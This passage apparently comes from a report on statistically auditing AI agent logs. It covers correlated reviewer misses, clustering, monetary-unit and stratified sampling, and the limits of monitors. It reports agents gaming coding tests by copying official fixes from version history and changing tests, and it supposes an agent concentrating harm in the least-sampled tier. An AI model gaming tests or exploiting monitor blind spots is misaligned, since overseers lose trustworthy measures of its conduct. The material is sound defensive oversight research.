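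Reviews tend to miss the same items when some items are harder to spot than others. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed people the same displays of letters twice. When the letters were clear, people missed a target both times about as often as they would if the two misses were independent. When the letters varied in contrast against a noisy background, people tended to miss the same faint ones again. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, later found that, in displays containing a faint target, repeat misses of the same target were almost twice as common as expected by chance (12.8% against 6.8%).

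Those experiments tested one person looking twice, but breast screening shows a similar pattern with two people. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists had read without knowing each other's verdicts. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second added 82. Another 168 were found through a further check or before the next screening round, so the first reader had found 71% of the 866 known cancers. If the second reader had been just as good and had missed cancers independently of the first, they would have found about 178 of the 250 that the first reader missed, rather than 82. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, which would make this comparison exaggerate how much the two readers' misses overlapped.

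The shortfall was smaller in another programme. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a sensitivity of 87.8% with one reader and 94.8% with two. If the two readers' misses had been independent, sensitivity with two would have been 98.5%.

AI reviewers have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten AI models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. That made the ten worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges, which agrees with a standard formula for k equally correlated votes:

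k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By the same formula, no number of such judges would be equivalent to more than about 4.8 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because a majority vote combined its verdicts with those of weaker judges.

Choosing a monitor from a different developer should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture, and when they were more accurate. The best available monitors may therefore be the most likely to share blind spots. A monitor can also be related to the agent, as when Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview. Such a monitor may overlook a mistake for the same reason the agent made it.

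Reading new actions usually lowers the upper bound more than reading the same actions twice. Suppose reviewers with 80% sensitivity have time for 2n readings. If they read n actions twice and their misses are independent, the bound is 3/(0.96n), or about 3.1/n. If they read 2n different actions once, the bound is 3/(0.8 × 2n), or about 1.9/n. Reading new actions is always better for the bound when sensitivity is known and the same for every kind of harm. A second reviewer helps more if they have different expertise, because they may recognise a kind of harm that the first never does. Double reading also makes sense when missing a single harmful action in the sample would have very serious consequences.

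### False alarms

Reviewers also mistake harmless actions for harmful ones. These errors only raise the upper bound, so they don't create false assurance, but they can make assurance almost impossible to obtain. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless action in 1,000, an agent that never does anything harmful has only a 5% chance of having no actions flagged in a sample of 3,000.

Attempts to raise sensitivity often increase false alarms. In the Dutch screening programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, the second reader increased them from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women.

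The usual solution is to have a more senior reviewer check each finding before it counts. That reviewer can also dismiss a correct finding, which then counts as a miss. A seeded test should therefore include this check and count a seed as caught only if the final verdict is that the action was harmful.

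## Clustered actions and harms of unequal size

The bounds so far treat the actions in a log as separate and count every harmful one equally. But agents work in runs, where one misunderstanding can lead to dozens of harmful actions. The damage from a single action also varies, from nothing to the loss of a database. Reviewers therefore have to decide what to sample from the log and how to weight the harmful actions they find.

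### Actions, trajectories and groups

Reviewers can judge single actions, whole trajectories, or groups of trajectories that share something, such as a customer or a codebase.

A hypothetical customer-support agent may grant each customer up to $500 of goodwill credit a month. One customer complains twelve times in a month, and the agent handles each complaint in a separate run and grants $50. The total is $600, so the last two credits break the rule. A reviewer who reads any one run will see a reasonable response to a complaint. Even reviewing every run one at a time would not help, because the reviewer's sensitivity to this kind of harm is zero. The reviewer would have to look at the customer's whole month to recognise it.

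Larger units let reviewers recognise more kinds of harm, but they take much longer to read. Suppose a log has a million actions, grouped into 10,000 trajectories of 100 actions each and 500 projects of 20 trajectories each.

| Unit of review | Harm that reviewers can recognise | Clean units needed to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence | Actions to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | An action that is wrong by itself, such as deleting all the tests | 299 | 299 |
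| Trajectory | Also harm that depends on other steps, such as skipping a failed test and not reporting it | 294 | 29,400 |
| Project | Also harm that builds up over several runs | 225 | 450,000 |

The 1% also means something different in each row. If 1% of trajectories are harmful, the log could contain between 100 and 10,000 harmful actions. When trajectories differ in length, the share of harmful actions can exceed the share of harmful trajectories. If the longest 1% of trajectories contain 20% of all actions, a 1% bound on harmful trajectories still allows up to 20% of actions to be harmful.

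The written standard should determine the unit to check. If it limits the credits each customer can receive, the check should cover each customer's total, which an ordinary program can compute from the entire log without sampling. Reviewers are more useful for finding harm that a simple total doesn't reveal, and they need to see related runs when they judge a trajectory.

### When 3,000 actions are worth 275

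Clustering does not weaken a simple random sample of actions, because the chance that such a sample is clean depends on how many harmful actions the log contains, not on where they are. Clustering matters when reviewers save time by opening a few trajectories and reading every action in them. If they read 30 trajectories of 100 actions each, the 3,000 actions they check come from only 30 trajectories.

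Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. Bilukha (2008), in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method, divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same data. The usual formula is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of actions reviewed per trajectory, and ρ is the correlation between actions in the same trajectory. When ρ is 0, actions in the same trajectory are no more alike than actions from different trajectories, and when it is 1, either all of a trajectory's actions are harmful or none are.

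With 100 actions per trajectory and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 3,000 actions then carry about as much information as 3,000/10.9 ≈ 275 independent ones. If all are clean, the upper bound is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Spreading the same effort over more trajectories reduces the loss. Bilukha compared health surveys of 30 children in each of 30 places (900 children) with surveys of three children in each of 67 places (201 children). The smaller survey's confidence interval was 15% narrower when the larger survey had a design effect of 10, but 55% wider when the larger survey's design effect was 2.

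### Why the correction is unsafe for rare harm

The calculation above assumed a correlation of 0.1, but a clean sample contains no harmful actions and so gives no information about how they cluster. The same 30 clean trajectories lead to very different bounds on the rate of harmful actions, depending on the assumed correlation:

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent actions | Upper bound at 95% |
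|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1,508 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 9.5% |

A company could use the correlation from a more common kind of harm, but clustering varies greatly with what reviewers count. In the surveys Bilukha discusses, typical design effects ranged from 1.2–2 for malnutrition to 10 or more for access to drinking water. An agent's careless slips may be scattered over many runs, but a misread instruction can affect every step of one run.

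The design effect also describes the variance of an average, which is a poor guide when there are very few events to average. In Bilukha's example, the expected number of deaths among young children in a survey of about 200 households is only 1.8, so the estimate would be unstable even with a low design effect. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* reports a related problem in medicine, where the accuracy of a confidence interval depends on the assumed pattern of differences between hospitals or doctors when events are uncommon and their frequency varies between them.

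Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that early methods assumed a uniform population, in which every animal is equally likely to be infected. This assumption usually fails because animals live in herds. One surveillance plan in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* calls for testing 3,000 deer and related animals, 30 in each of 100 areas. According to the plan, this is equivalent to ruling out an overall infection rate of 0.1%, but 100 areas can rule out only a 3% rate of infected areas. If the disease had infected half the animals in 2% of the areas, one animal in 100 would be infected, ten times the 0.1% rate, yet the sample would miss every infected area 13% of the time.

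Sampling whole trajectories and counting each as one item, harmful or not, is simpler, as in the *AGENT-RISK* experiments. The formulas for single actions then apply without any assumption about correlation. The 30 clean trajectories rule out a harmful-trajectory rate of 9.5% or more. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% in a very large log takes about 3,000 trajectories, or 300,000 actions, which would take 5,000 hours to read at one minute per action.

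If trajectories vary in length, reviewers can instead sample actions at random and read the whole trajectory around each one for context before judging the action. The bound then applies to actions. A trajectory's chance of selection is proportional to its length, just as an invoice's is often proportional to its value in a financial audit.

### Drawing dollars instead of invoices

A bound on the number of harmful actions leads to a bound on total harm only through a ceiling on the harm from each one:

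total harm ≤ largest number of harmful actions × largest harm per action

If a clean sample bounds the number of harmful actions at 1,000 and each can cost at most $500, the total cost is at most $500,000. This bound can be far too pessimistic because it counts every harmful action at the $500 maximum.

Financial auditors solved this problem with *monetary-unit sampling*, which treats each dollar in an account as a separate item. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began working on the problem in the late 1950s and developed the method with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan. The method gives a usable bound even when a sample contains no errors, which is common because most items in an account are correct.

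The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) gives the sample size, when auditors expect no errors, as

n = total value × 3.00 / tolerable error

The 3.00 is the constant for 95% confidence, the same one as in the rule of three. Suppose a company reports $10 million of invoices, and the auditors could tolerate $300,000 of overstatement. They need 100 draws and proceed as follows:

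1. They shuffle the invoices and keep a running total of their value.
2. They divide $10 million by 100 to get an interval of $100,000.
3. They pick a random starting dollar within the first interval, say the 37,000th, and then every 100,000th dollar after it.
4. They examine each invoice that contains a selected dollar.

When auditors sample one dollar in every $100,000, a $200 invoice has a 0.2% chance of selection and a $20,000 invoice has a 20% chance. They always examine invoices of $100,000 or more. If they find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the overstatement is 3.00 times the $100,000 interval, or $300,000. If 3% of the dollars were false, 100 random dollars would all be genuine with probability 0.97^100, or about 4.8%.

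Some errors affect only part of an invoice. If one of the 100 draws finds an invoice overstated by 25%, the exact bound rises from 2.95% to 3.38% of the account, or from $295,000 to $338,000. If the whole invoice were false, the bound would rise to 4.66%. Stringer devised this way of counting partial errors. When the National Academies described it, nobody had proved that it always achieves the stated confidence, but simulations suggested that it does and that it may be too cautious.

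The method assumes that no item can be overstated by more than its recorded value. Hall and colleagues explain that election auditors have adopted the same kind of sampling, using the largest possible error in a batch of ballots in place of the dollar value.

### Risk-limiting financial audits

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines monetary sampling with the running scores of election audits to estimate the misstated fraction of the money to within a chosen width, such as five percentage points, at a stated confidence. Auditors could reach this precision with certainty by examining transactions from the largest down until the rest made up less than 5% of the money. Random draws usually let them stop much earlier.

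The auditors draw one transaction at a time and never draw the same one twice. They can change the probabilities before every draw, as long as they know them. To correct for unequal chances, they divide each finding by the probability of drawing it:

value of a draw = misstated fraction of the item × its share of the money / its probability of selection

Suppose three transactions make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the money. The first is correct, the second is half misstated and the third is entirely misstated, so the true misstated fraction is 15% + 10% = 25%. The estimate from the first draw is the selected transaction's misstated share of the money divided by its chance of selection. If those chances are 50%, 25% and 25%, the possible estimates are 0, 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Their average, weighted by the chances of selection, is 0.25, which equals the true fraction. Other probabilities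 would give the same average, provided that every misstated transaction has some chance of selection.

As in election audits, the auditors use running scores to narrow the range of possible misstated fractions after each draw. They can also narrow it with arithmetic, because the misstated fraction must be at least the share of money they have already found to be misstated, and at most that share plus the share they have not yet examined.

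The choice of probabilities affects how quickly the interval narrows. Ideally, auditors would draw transactions in proportion to the amount misstated. In the example, the probabilities would be 0, 60% and 40%, and every possible draw would have a value of exactly 0.25. Auditors don't know the misstated amounts in advance, but they can use an AI system's predictions instead, which Shekhar and colleagues call *side information*.

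Bad predictions can produce extreme values. If the system gave the entirely false transaction only a 1% chance of selection, its value would be 0.10/0.01 = 10 when auditors drew it. Auditors who don't know how accurate the predictions are must allow for such values, so their interval narrows slowly.

Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer a safer option, in which auditors draw items by monetary value and use the predictions only to adjust the results. The adjustment compares the prediction for each drawn item with the average prediction expected from that draw, and its weight is set using earlier draws. The confidence guarantee holds even if the predictions are useless.

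The simulated accounts used to test these methods had large transactions that were on average between 10 and 1,000 times the size of small ones. Sampling by value gave narrower intervals than sampling every transaction with equal probability in all four settings, especially when only a few transactions were large. Without the arithmetic limits, equal-probability sampling had to examine every transaction to reach the required precision. Using predictions within 10% of the truth to guide the sampling reduced the work further. When the quality of the predictions was unknown, the safer method saved a lot of work if they were closely related to the true errors and little otherwise. The simulations do not show how accurate an AI system would be on a real company's books.

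### What could stand in for money in an agent log

For agents, the equivalent of an invoice's value is the most harm an action could do. Suppose a company assigns this maximum to each type of action, in effect dividing the log into tiers, and samples 3,000 of a million actions.

| Type of action | Actions | Ceiling per action | Total possible harm | Draws with equal chances | Draws in proportion to the ceiling |
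|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | 900,000 | $10 | $9 million | 2,700 | 365 |
| Database changes | 90,000 | $500 | $45 million | 270 | 1,824 |
| Payments | 10,000 | $2,000 | $20 million | 30 | 811 |

If every action is equally likely to be sampled and the sample is clean, the log could still contain about 1,000 harmful actions. All of them could be payments, so the bound on total harm is about $2 million. If actions are instead sampled in proportion to their harm ceilings, a clean sample limits total harm to about 0.1% of the $74 million possible, or $74,000. This bound is 27 times lower for the same amount of review.

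That figure is reliable only if the ceilings are. The $2,000 ceiling for payments is sound if the payment system rejects anything larger, but the $500 ceiling for database changes may be a guess. If a database change could cost $5 million, using that amount as the ceiling for all 90,000 changes would raise the total possible harm to about $450 billion and the bound to about $450 million.

Where no system enforces a limit, companies could measure an action's size by the number of records it changes, the level of access it uses or the hours needed to reverse it. Each measure can miss harmful actions. For example, a command that displays a password changes no records, so its size would be zero under the first measure and reviewers would never sample it. The National Academies advise auditors to examine items with zero recorded value separately for the same reason. Two actions may also do more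 damage together than the sum of their separate ceilings.

A monitor's suspicion score estimates how likely an action is to be harmful, not how much damage it could do, so it can't replace a ceiling on that damage. The score could serve as side information in the method of Shekhar and colleagues, where a poor score wastes effort but doesn't invalidate the bound. A harm-weighted bound is most credible for actions with enforced limits, such as payments, refunds and purchases of computing time. For other actions, the company should publish the ceilings with the bound so that outsiders can judge them.

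### The single irreversible act

Suppose one action in a million deletes the only copy of a customer's records. If reviewers later sample a fraction f of all actions, they will find that deletion with probability at most f, and by then the records will be gone.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls for auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose misstatement alone could reach the tolerable amount. Monetary-unit sampling gives a similar rule with a lower threshold, about a third of the tolerable amount at 95% confidence. Under that second rule, a company that could tolerate $90,000 of harm in a month would examine every action that might do $30,000 or more.

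Auditors can do this after the transactions, because the company can still correct its accounts before publishing them. An agent's irreversible actions need review before they run. At ten minutes each, reviewing 200 such actions a month takes about 33 hours. Reviewing 20,000 takes more than 3,300 hours, and the company would do better to make the actions less dangerous. With a backup that the agent can't delete, the company can repair in a few hours what would otherwise be a permanent loss. Backups also help when a reviewer approves a harmful action by mistake.

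AI safety researchers distinguish failed audits, in which reviewers don't recognise the harm they examine, from concentrated failures, in which a catastrophe takes so few actions or so little time that review comes too late. A higher sampling rate makes reviewers more likely to draw one of a few harmful actions, but it doesn't help if the harm is done before they read the sample. If 500 agents make the same destructive change within an hour, a 2% sample will almost certainly include at least one of those changes, but if reviewers read it a week later, all 500 will already have taken effect. Capping how many agents can make such a change before someone has checked its results would contain the damage at any sampling rate.

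## Sampling at different rates by risk

Most of the calculations so far assume that every action in a log has the same chance of review. A company whose agents both correct spelling and issue refunds would rather spend its reviewers' time on the refunds. It can divide the log into *tiers*, which statisticians call strata, and draw a random sample from each tier at a rate set for that tier.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month and reviewers have time to read 20,000 of them. The company sorts the actions into three tiers. Each tier has a *harm weight*, the most harm that one action in it can do, on a scale where the least dangerous actions have a weight of 1. The company considers two plans:

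| Tier | Actions | Harm weight | Reviews under a uniform plan | Reviews under a risk-based plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 100 | 200 (2%) | 10,000 (100%) |
| B | 190,000 | 10 | 3,800 (2%) | 7,600 (4%) |
| C | 800,000 | 1 | 16,000 (2%) | 2,400 (0.3%) |

If reviewers recognise every harmful action they read and find none under either plan, the plan that gives the lower upper bound depends on whether the company counts harmful actions or weighs them by their harm.

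### Adding up a bound for each tier

The simplest way to combine tiers is to calculate an upper bound for each one and add the results. Under the risk-based plan, reviewers have read all of tier A, so it contains no harmful actions. If tier B contains D harmful actions, the 4% sample misses all of them with probability about 0.96^D. In tier C the probability is about 0.997^D. Setting each probability to 5% gives bounds of 73 actions in tier B and 997 in tier C.

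Each of those bounds has its own 5% chance of being too low. For 95% confidence that both are right, the company needs about 97.47% confidence in each, because 0.9747 × 0.9747 ≈ 0.95. The bounds then rise to 90 and 1,224, which add up to 1,314.

*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) calls this approach "unnecessarily conservative". If the log contained 90 harmful actions in tier B and 1,224 in tier C, the chance that both samples would miss them all would be about 0.06%, far below the 5% that the company accepted. The approach becomes more conservative as the number of tiers grows. Under the uniform plan, three separate bounds add up to about 600 harmful actions, while a single bound for the whole log is 148.

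Election auditors have used this kind of addition because it is easy to carry out. In a version that Lindeman and colleagues describe for Colorado, auditors divide both the tolerable error and the risk limit between two groups of counties. For example, risk limits of 4% and 1.04% give an overall limit of just under 5%. Lindeman and colleagues also found that each group can use the whole 5% if a failed audit in either one automatically leads to a full hand count in both. The company could do something similar by fixing limits of 73 and 997 harmful actions for the two tiers before the draw and giving assurance only if both samples are clean. If the log contained more than 1,070 harmful actions in total, at least one tier would be over its limit, and that tier would have at most a 5% chance of a clean sample.

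Separate bounds are still useful when the company needs a guarantee for each tier, for instance because different managers are responsible for payments and file edits. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) distinguishes local from global guarantees in this way, and notes that a method that tests only the overall average can be much more efficient.

### Searching for the worst division

A company that only wants a bound on the total can work out which division of harmful actions among the tiers would be most likely to escape detection. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* for Colorado, where a statewide contest included two kinds of county. Most counties had machines that recorded how they had read each ballot, so auditors could compare the record with the paper. A few had older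 machines without such records, so auditors could only tally a sample of ballots, which takes many more ballots to reach the same risk limit.

SUITE starts from the assumption that the reported winner lost, which requires a certain total amount of counting error. The auditors then proceed as follows:

1. They choose one way of dividing that error between the two groups of counties.
2. For each group, they calculate a P-value for the hypothesis that it contains at least its share of the error.
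3. They combine the two P-values into one with a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which adds their logarithms.
4. They repeat this for every possible division and keep the largest combined P-value.
5. They stop if even that P-value is below the risk limit.

In one example, voters cast 110,000 ballots, about 9% of them in counties with older machines, and the margin was 1.8% of all ballots. A sample of 1,200 ballots was enough to confirm a correct outcome at a 10% risk limit in 94% of simulations. If every county had had the newer machines and the audit had found no errors, auditors would have needed 263 ballots. Without the machine records, they would have expected to examine about 14,000. Officials in Kalamazoo, Michigan, used SUITE in a pilot audit in 2018 and measured a risk of 3.7%. Stark later applied a newer method, ONEAudit, to the same data and got 2%.

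The same search works for the agent log, and clean samples make it easier. With D_B harmful actions in tier B and D_C in tier C, the chance that both samples miss all of them is

0.96^(D_B) × 0.997^(D_C)

A division remains possible at 95% confidence as long as this chance is above 5%. Taking logarithms turns that condition into a kind of budget:

0.0408 × D_B + 0.0030 × D_C < 3.00

Each harmful action in tier B uses as much of the budget as 13.6 harmful actions in tier C. If 50 are in tier B, there is room for about 318 in tier C, or 368 in total. The total is largest when none are in tier B, which leaves room for 997 in tier C. The count bound is therefore 997, compared with 1,314 from adding separate bounds for the tiers.

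Multiplying the two chances directly is exact, whereas Fisher's formula would be too cautious here and would give a bound of about 1,580. The formula sets its threshold for P-values that can take any value between 0 and 1, but here only one result, no findings in any tier, leads to assurance.

Companies that review continuously can combine tiers in a similar way. Spertus and Stark's method keeps a running score for each tier, like the scores described earlier that had to reach 20, and multiplies them. Two tiers can rule out a given division with a score of about 4.5 each, since 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20. With separate bounds, each tier would need a score of about 39. Reviewers can also choose which tier to draw from next based on what they have found so far. Some versions of the method need too much computation to be practical with more than two or three tiers. Spertus and colleagues warn against the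 usual textbook method, a stratified form of Student's t-test. It can give false assurance more often than its stated error rate when nearly all items are fine and a few are very bad, as is probably the case in most agent logs.

### Counting harm and weighing it

Under the uniform plan, a harmful action in any tier has a 98% chance of escaping review, so dividing the actions into tiers makes no difference and the count bound is 148. The risk-based plan uses the same 20,000 reviews, but its count bound is almost seven times as high because Tier C contains 80% of the actions and gets only 12% of the reviews.

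Statisticians disagree about how often stratifying a sample makes an estimate worse. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) quotes descriptions of this outcome that range from "an academic curiosity" to "quite conceivable". It also shows that sampling every stratum at the same rate limits how much worse the estimate can get. A company that takes most of its reviews away from its largest tier will certainly get a worse bound on the number of harmful actions.

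The comparison reverses when the company weights harmful actions by how much damage they can do. Under the uniform plan, all 148 could be in tier A, where each has a weight of 100, so the harm-weighted bound is about 14,800. Under the risk-based plan, tier A contains none. Tier B could hold 73 with a weight of 10 each, for a total of about 734, or tier C could hold 997 with a weight of 1 each. A mixture of the two would total less than tier C alone, because replacing 13.6 actions in tier C with one in tier B reduces the harm from 13.6 to 10. The harm-weighted bound is therefore also 997, about a fifteenth of the bound under the uniform plan.

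A company that says it reviews all high-risk actions may therefore have a good bound on total harm but a poor one on the number of violations, and it should say which bound it is claiming.

### The best rates for a given number of reviews

The risk-based plan can be improved, because reviewers spend half their time reading all of tier A, while tier C sets the bound.

Let f be the sampling rate in a tier and w its harm weight. Each harmful action in the tier uses −ln(1 − f) of the budget of 3.00, so the tier could hold up to 3.00 / −ln(1 − f) of them. The most harm the tier could contain is

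3.00 × w / −ln(1 − f)

Since every action in a tier uses the same share of the budget and adds the same harm, the worst division puts everything in the tier where this figure is highest. That highest figure is the harm-weighted bound. To bring the bound down to some level H, the company has to bring every tier down to H. Reviewing a tier any more than that has no effect on the bound, because another tier then sets it. The cheapest plan therefore makes the figure equal to H in every tier:

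−ln(1 − f) = 3.00 × w / H

In other words, −ln(1 − f) should be proportional to the harm weight. Solving for the sampling rate gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(w/H)

The company then finds the value of H at which reviews across all tiers total 20,000. That value is about 509, which gives 4,448 reviews in tier A, 10,858 in tier B and 4,694 in tier C.

| | Uniform plan | Risk-based plan | Best plan for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
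| Sampling rates in A, B and C | 2%, 2%, 2% | 100%, 4%, 0.3% | 44.5%, 5.7%, 0.59% |
| Most harm if all of it is in tier A | 14,800 | 0 | 509 |
| Most harm if all of it is in tier B | 1,480 | 734 | 509 |
| Most harm if all of it is in tier C | 148 | 997 | 509 |
| **Harm-weighted bound** | **14,800** | **997** | **509** |
| **Count bound** | **148** | **997** | **509** |

Reading less than half of the most dangerous tier nearly halves the bound on total harm, because the reviews this frees lower the bound more when spent on other tiers. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives every tier the same rate, which is why the uniform plan has the best count bound.

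When the rates are low, −ln(1 − f) is close to f, so the rule is roughly the same as sampling actions in proportion to their harm ceilings, as in monetary-unit sampling. The difference between −ln(1 − f) and f matters for tier A. Exactly proportional rates would be 54%, 5.4% and 0.54%, and would give a bound of 553.

Nuclear inspectors have used this formula for decades. The IAEA (1982), the international agency that checks whether countries are secretly removing nuclear material, derived it in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. H is the amount of missing material that inspectors want to be able to detect, and w is the amount in one container. In the manual's example of a fuel plant, inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg of uranium. They check 470 of the 12,000 containers that hold 20 kg each, 475 of the 47,760 that hold 5 kg each, and 49 from five smaller groups,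 for a total of 994.

A thief could take all 1,500 kg from one group or split the theft among several. The manual calculates the chance of escaping detection for three such divisions, and it is between 4.3% and 4.9% in each. It then solves the problem again with game theory, in which the thief chooses the division that is hardest to detect and the inspectors choose the samples that minimize the thief's chance of escaping detection in that worst case. The sample sizes are almost the same, at 479 and 477 for the two large groups.

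The manual also shows that the effort of checking an item doesn't affect the sample sizes once inspectors have fixed the amount and the confidence level. The same is true for agent logs. If payments take ten times as long to review as file edits, the company still needs the same sampling rates to reach a bound of 509. It needs more hours to do the review, and if its hours are fixed, it has to accept a higher bound.

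The company can also choose the bound first and use the formula to find the review rates it needs. To limit total harm to 100 units, the weight of one action in tier A, it would have to review 95% of tier A, 26% of tier B and 3% of tier C. That is about 82,300 actions, four times the original budget, and it would reduce the limit on total harm to a fifth of its original level.

### Why the bound does not need a careless agent

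The risk-based plan's bound of 997 already assumes that every harmful action is in tier C, where reviewers are least likely to find it. The bound therefore doesn't depend on harmful actions being accidental or evenly spread. If an agent knew the sampling rates and put all its harmful actions in tier C, the bound would still hold at 95% confidence, provided that the agent couldn't predict which actions reviewers would draw. Knowing the rates might, however, lead the agent to do more harm.

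The harm-weighted bound does rely on the weights, just as the dollar bound relied on its ceilings. If an action in tier C could do 100 units of harm instead of 1, the bound would rise from 997 to 99,700. Nuclear inspectors have a milder form of this problem. Their formula assumes that every item in a group contains the same amount of material, but Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent. Any agent action whose possible harm nobody can estimate belongs in the highest tier.

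If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful actions they read, the company replaces f with 0.8 × f throughout, and the risk-based plan's bound rises from 997 to about 1,250. Reading all of tier A also no longer proves that it contains no harmful actions, because one there would have a 20% chance of going unrecognised.

When some harmful actions in a tier are easier to recognise than others, the set of actions least likely to be detected may include both kinds. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, studied this for nuclear material, where instruments detect a large removal from one container more easily than small removals from many. Their example uses invented but realistic figures for an enrichment plant that stores depleted, natural and enriched uranium. The thief's best choice is to take about a fifth of the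 target amount from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, which inspectors would detect only 11.2% of the time. Finding this division required a computer search, because neither a simple formula nor checking each group separately would have revealed it.

A company would need a similar search if its reviewers noticed large thefts but overlooked small ones. The cautious alternative is to use the reviewers' lowest sensitivity for any kind of harm in the tier.

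### Actions that no monitor flagged

A company whose reviewers read only the actions a monitor flags is in effect already using two tiers, with a sampling rate of zero for unflagged actions. Since −ln(1 − 0) = 0, a harmful action in the unflagged tier uses none of the budget, so the review sets no upper bound on the number of harmful actions there.

Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of the million actions, and reviewers read all 5,000 and confirm that 40 were harmful. The log could still contain up to 995,040 harmful actions, because every unflagged action could have been harmful. That bound is implausibly high, but the only reason to believe the true number is small is trust in the monitor.

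A monitor can miss a whole type of harm if nobody has told it what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a coding test in which some agents, instead of fixing bugs themselves, searched the project's version history and copied the official fix. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they described this way of cheating.

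A random sample of the unflagged actions gives the missing bound. If reviewers draw 3,000 of the 995,000 and find none harmful, at most about 992 of the unflagged actions are harmful at 95% confidence. Adding the 40 confirmed cases gives an upper bound of about 1,032 for the whole log. Because the sample is random, this bound does not depend on how good the monitor is. *AGENT-RISK* by Zhao and colleagues uses a similar division. Existing logs settle some agent runs completely, and a random sample of the unsettled runs can be rerun instead of all of them.

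The same sample also gives a lower bound on the share of harmful actions the monitor caught. If there are at most 1,032 harmful actions and the monitor flagged 40 of them, it caught at least 3.9%. This bound is weak, and raising it would take a much larger sample. To show that the monitor caught at least 90%, reviewers would have to rule out five or more harmful actions among the unflagged ones, which means reading about 45% of the unflagged actions and finding none that are harmful. A seeded test would measure the monitor with far less work.

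With 20,000 reviews, reading all the flagged actions leaves 15,000 for the unflagged ones. If that sample is clean, at most 197 unflagged actions are harmful. Sampling the whole log at 2% would reduce the maximum to 148 if the sample were clean, but this method would probably find only one of the 40 harmful actions that the monitor had flagged. Most companies should accept the higher maximum, since they also want to find harmful actions and repair the damage.

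### Finding an example and bounding a rate

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope for the first of those two jobs, helping people find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. It looks for actions that are common in one group of agent runs and uncommon in others. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests.

An AI model summarises each action in two short lines that leave out project names and other details. The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together, and compares how densely each group fills each area. Reviewers can explore the map or follow a suggested reading order, which favours areas where one group stands out and draws from different parts of the map. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so a million similar actions would cost around $3,000.

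The researchers tested the reading order on three sets of coding runs with known violations, such as copying answers from the project's history or changing the tests. They measured the average number of actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first violation.

| Set of runs | Share of actions that were violations | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
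| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. It also led the researchers to discover that one model in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code, was recovering the original code from the project's history. After the organisers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

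These figures do not make Hodoscope a better way to bound a rate. In random order, the number of actions reviewers read to find a violation is close to one divided by the share of violations, or about 6 when violations make up 17.3% of actions and about 90 when they make up 1.1%. A long random search without a finding is therefore evidence that violations are rare. With Hodoscope, the number of actions read does not track the share of violations in this way. Reviewers needed three or four actions in both ImpossibleBench and iQuest, although violations were three times as common in iQuest.

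If reviewers read 300 randomly drawn actions and find nothing harmful, they can rule out a rate above about 1%. The same result from 300 actions read in Hodoscope's order doesn't rule out any particular rate, because the remaining harmful actions may be ones that the tool ranks low. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this is likely in two situations. A misbehaviour that occurs in very few runs may not form a visible cluster on the map, and one that is equally common in every group doesn't make any group stand out.

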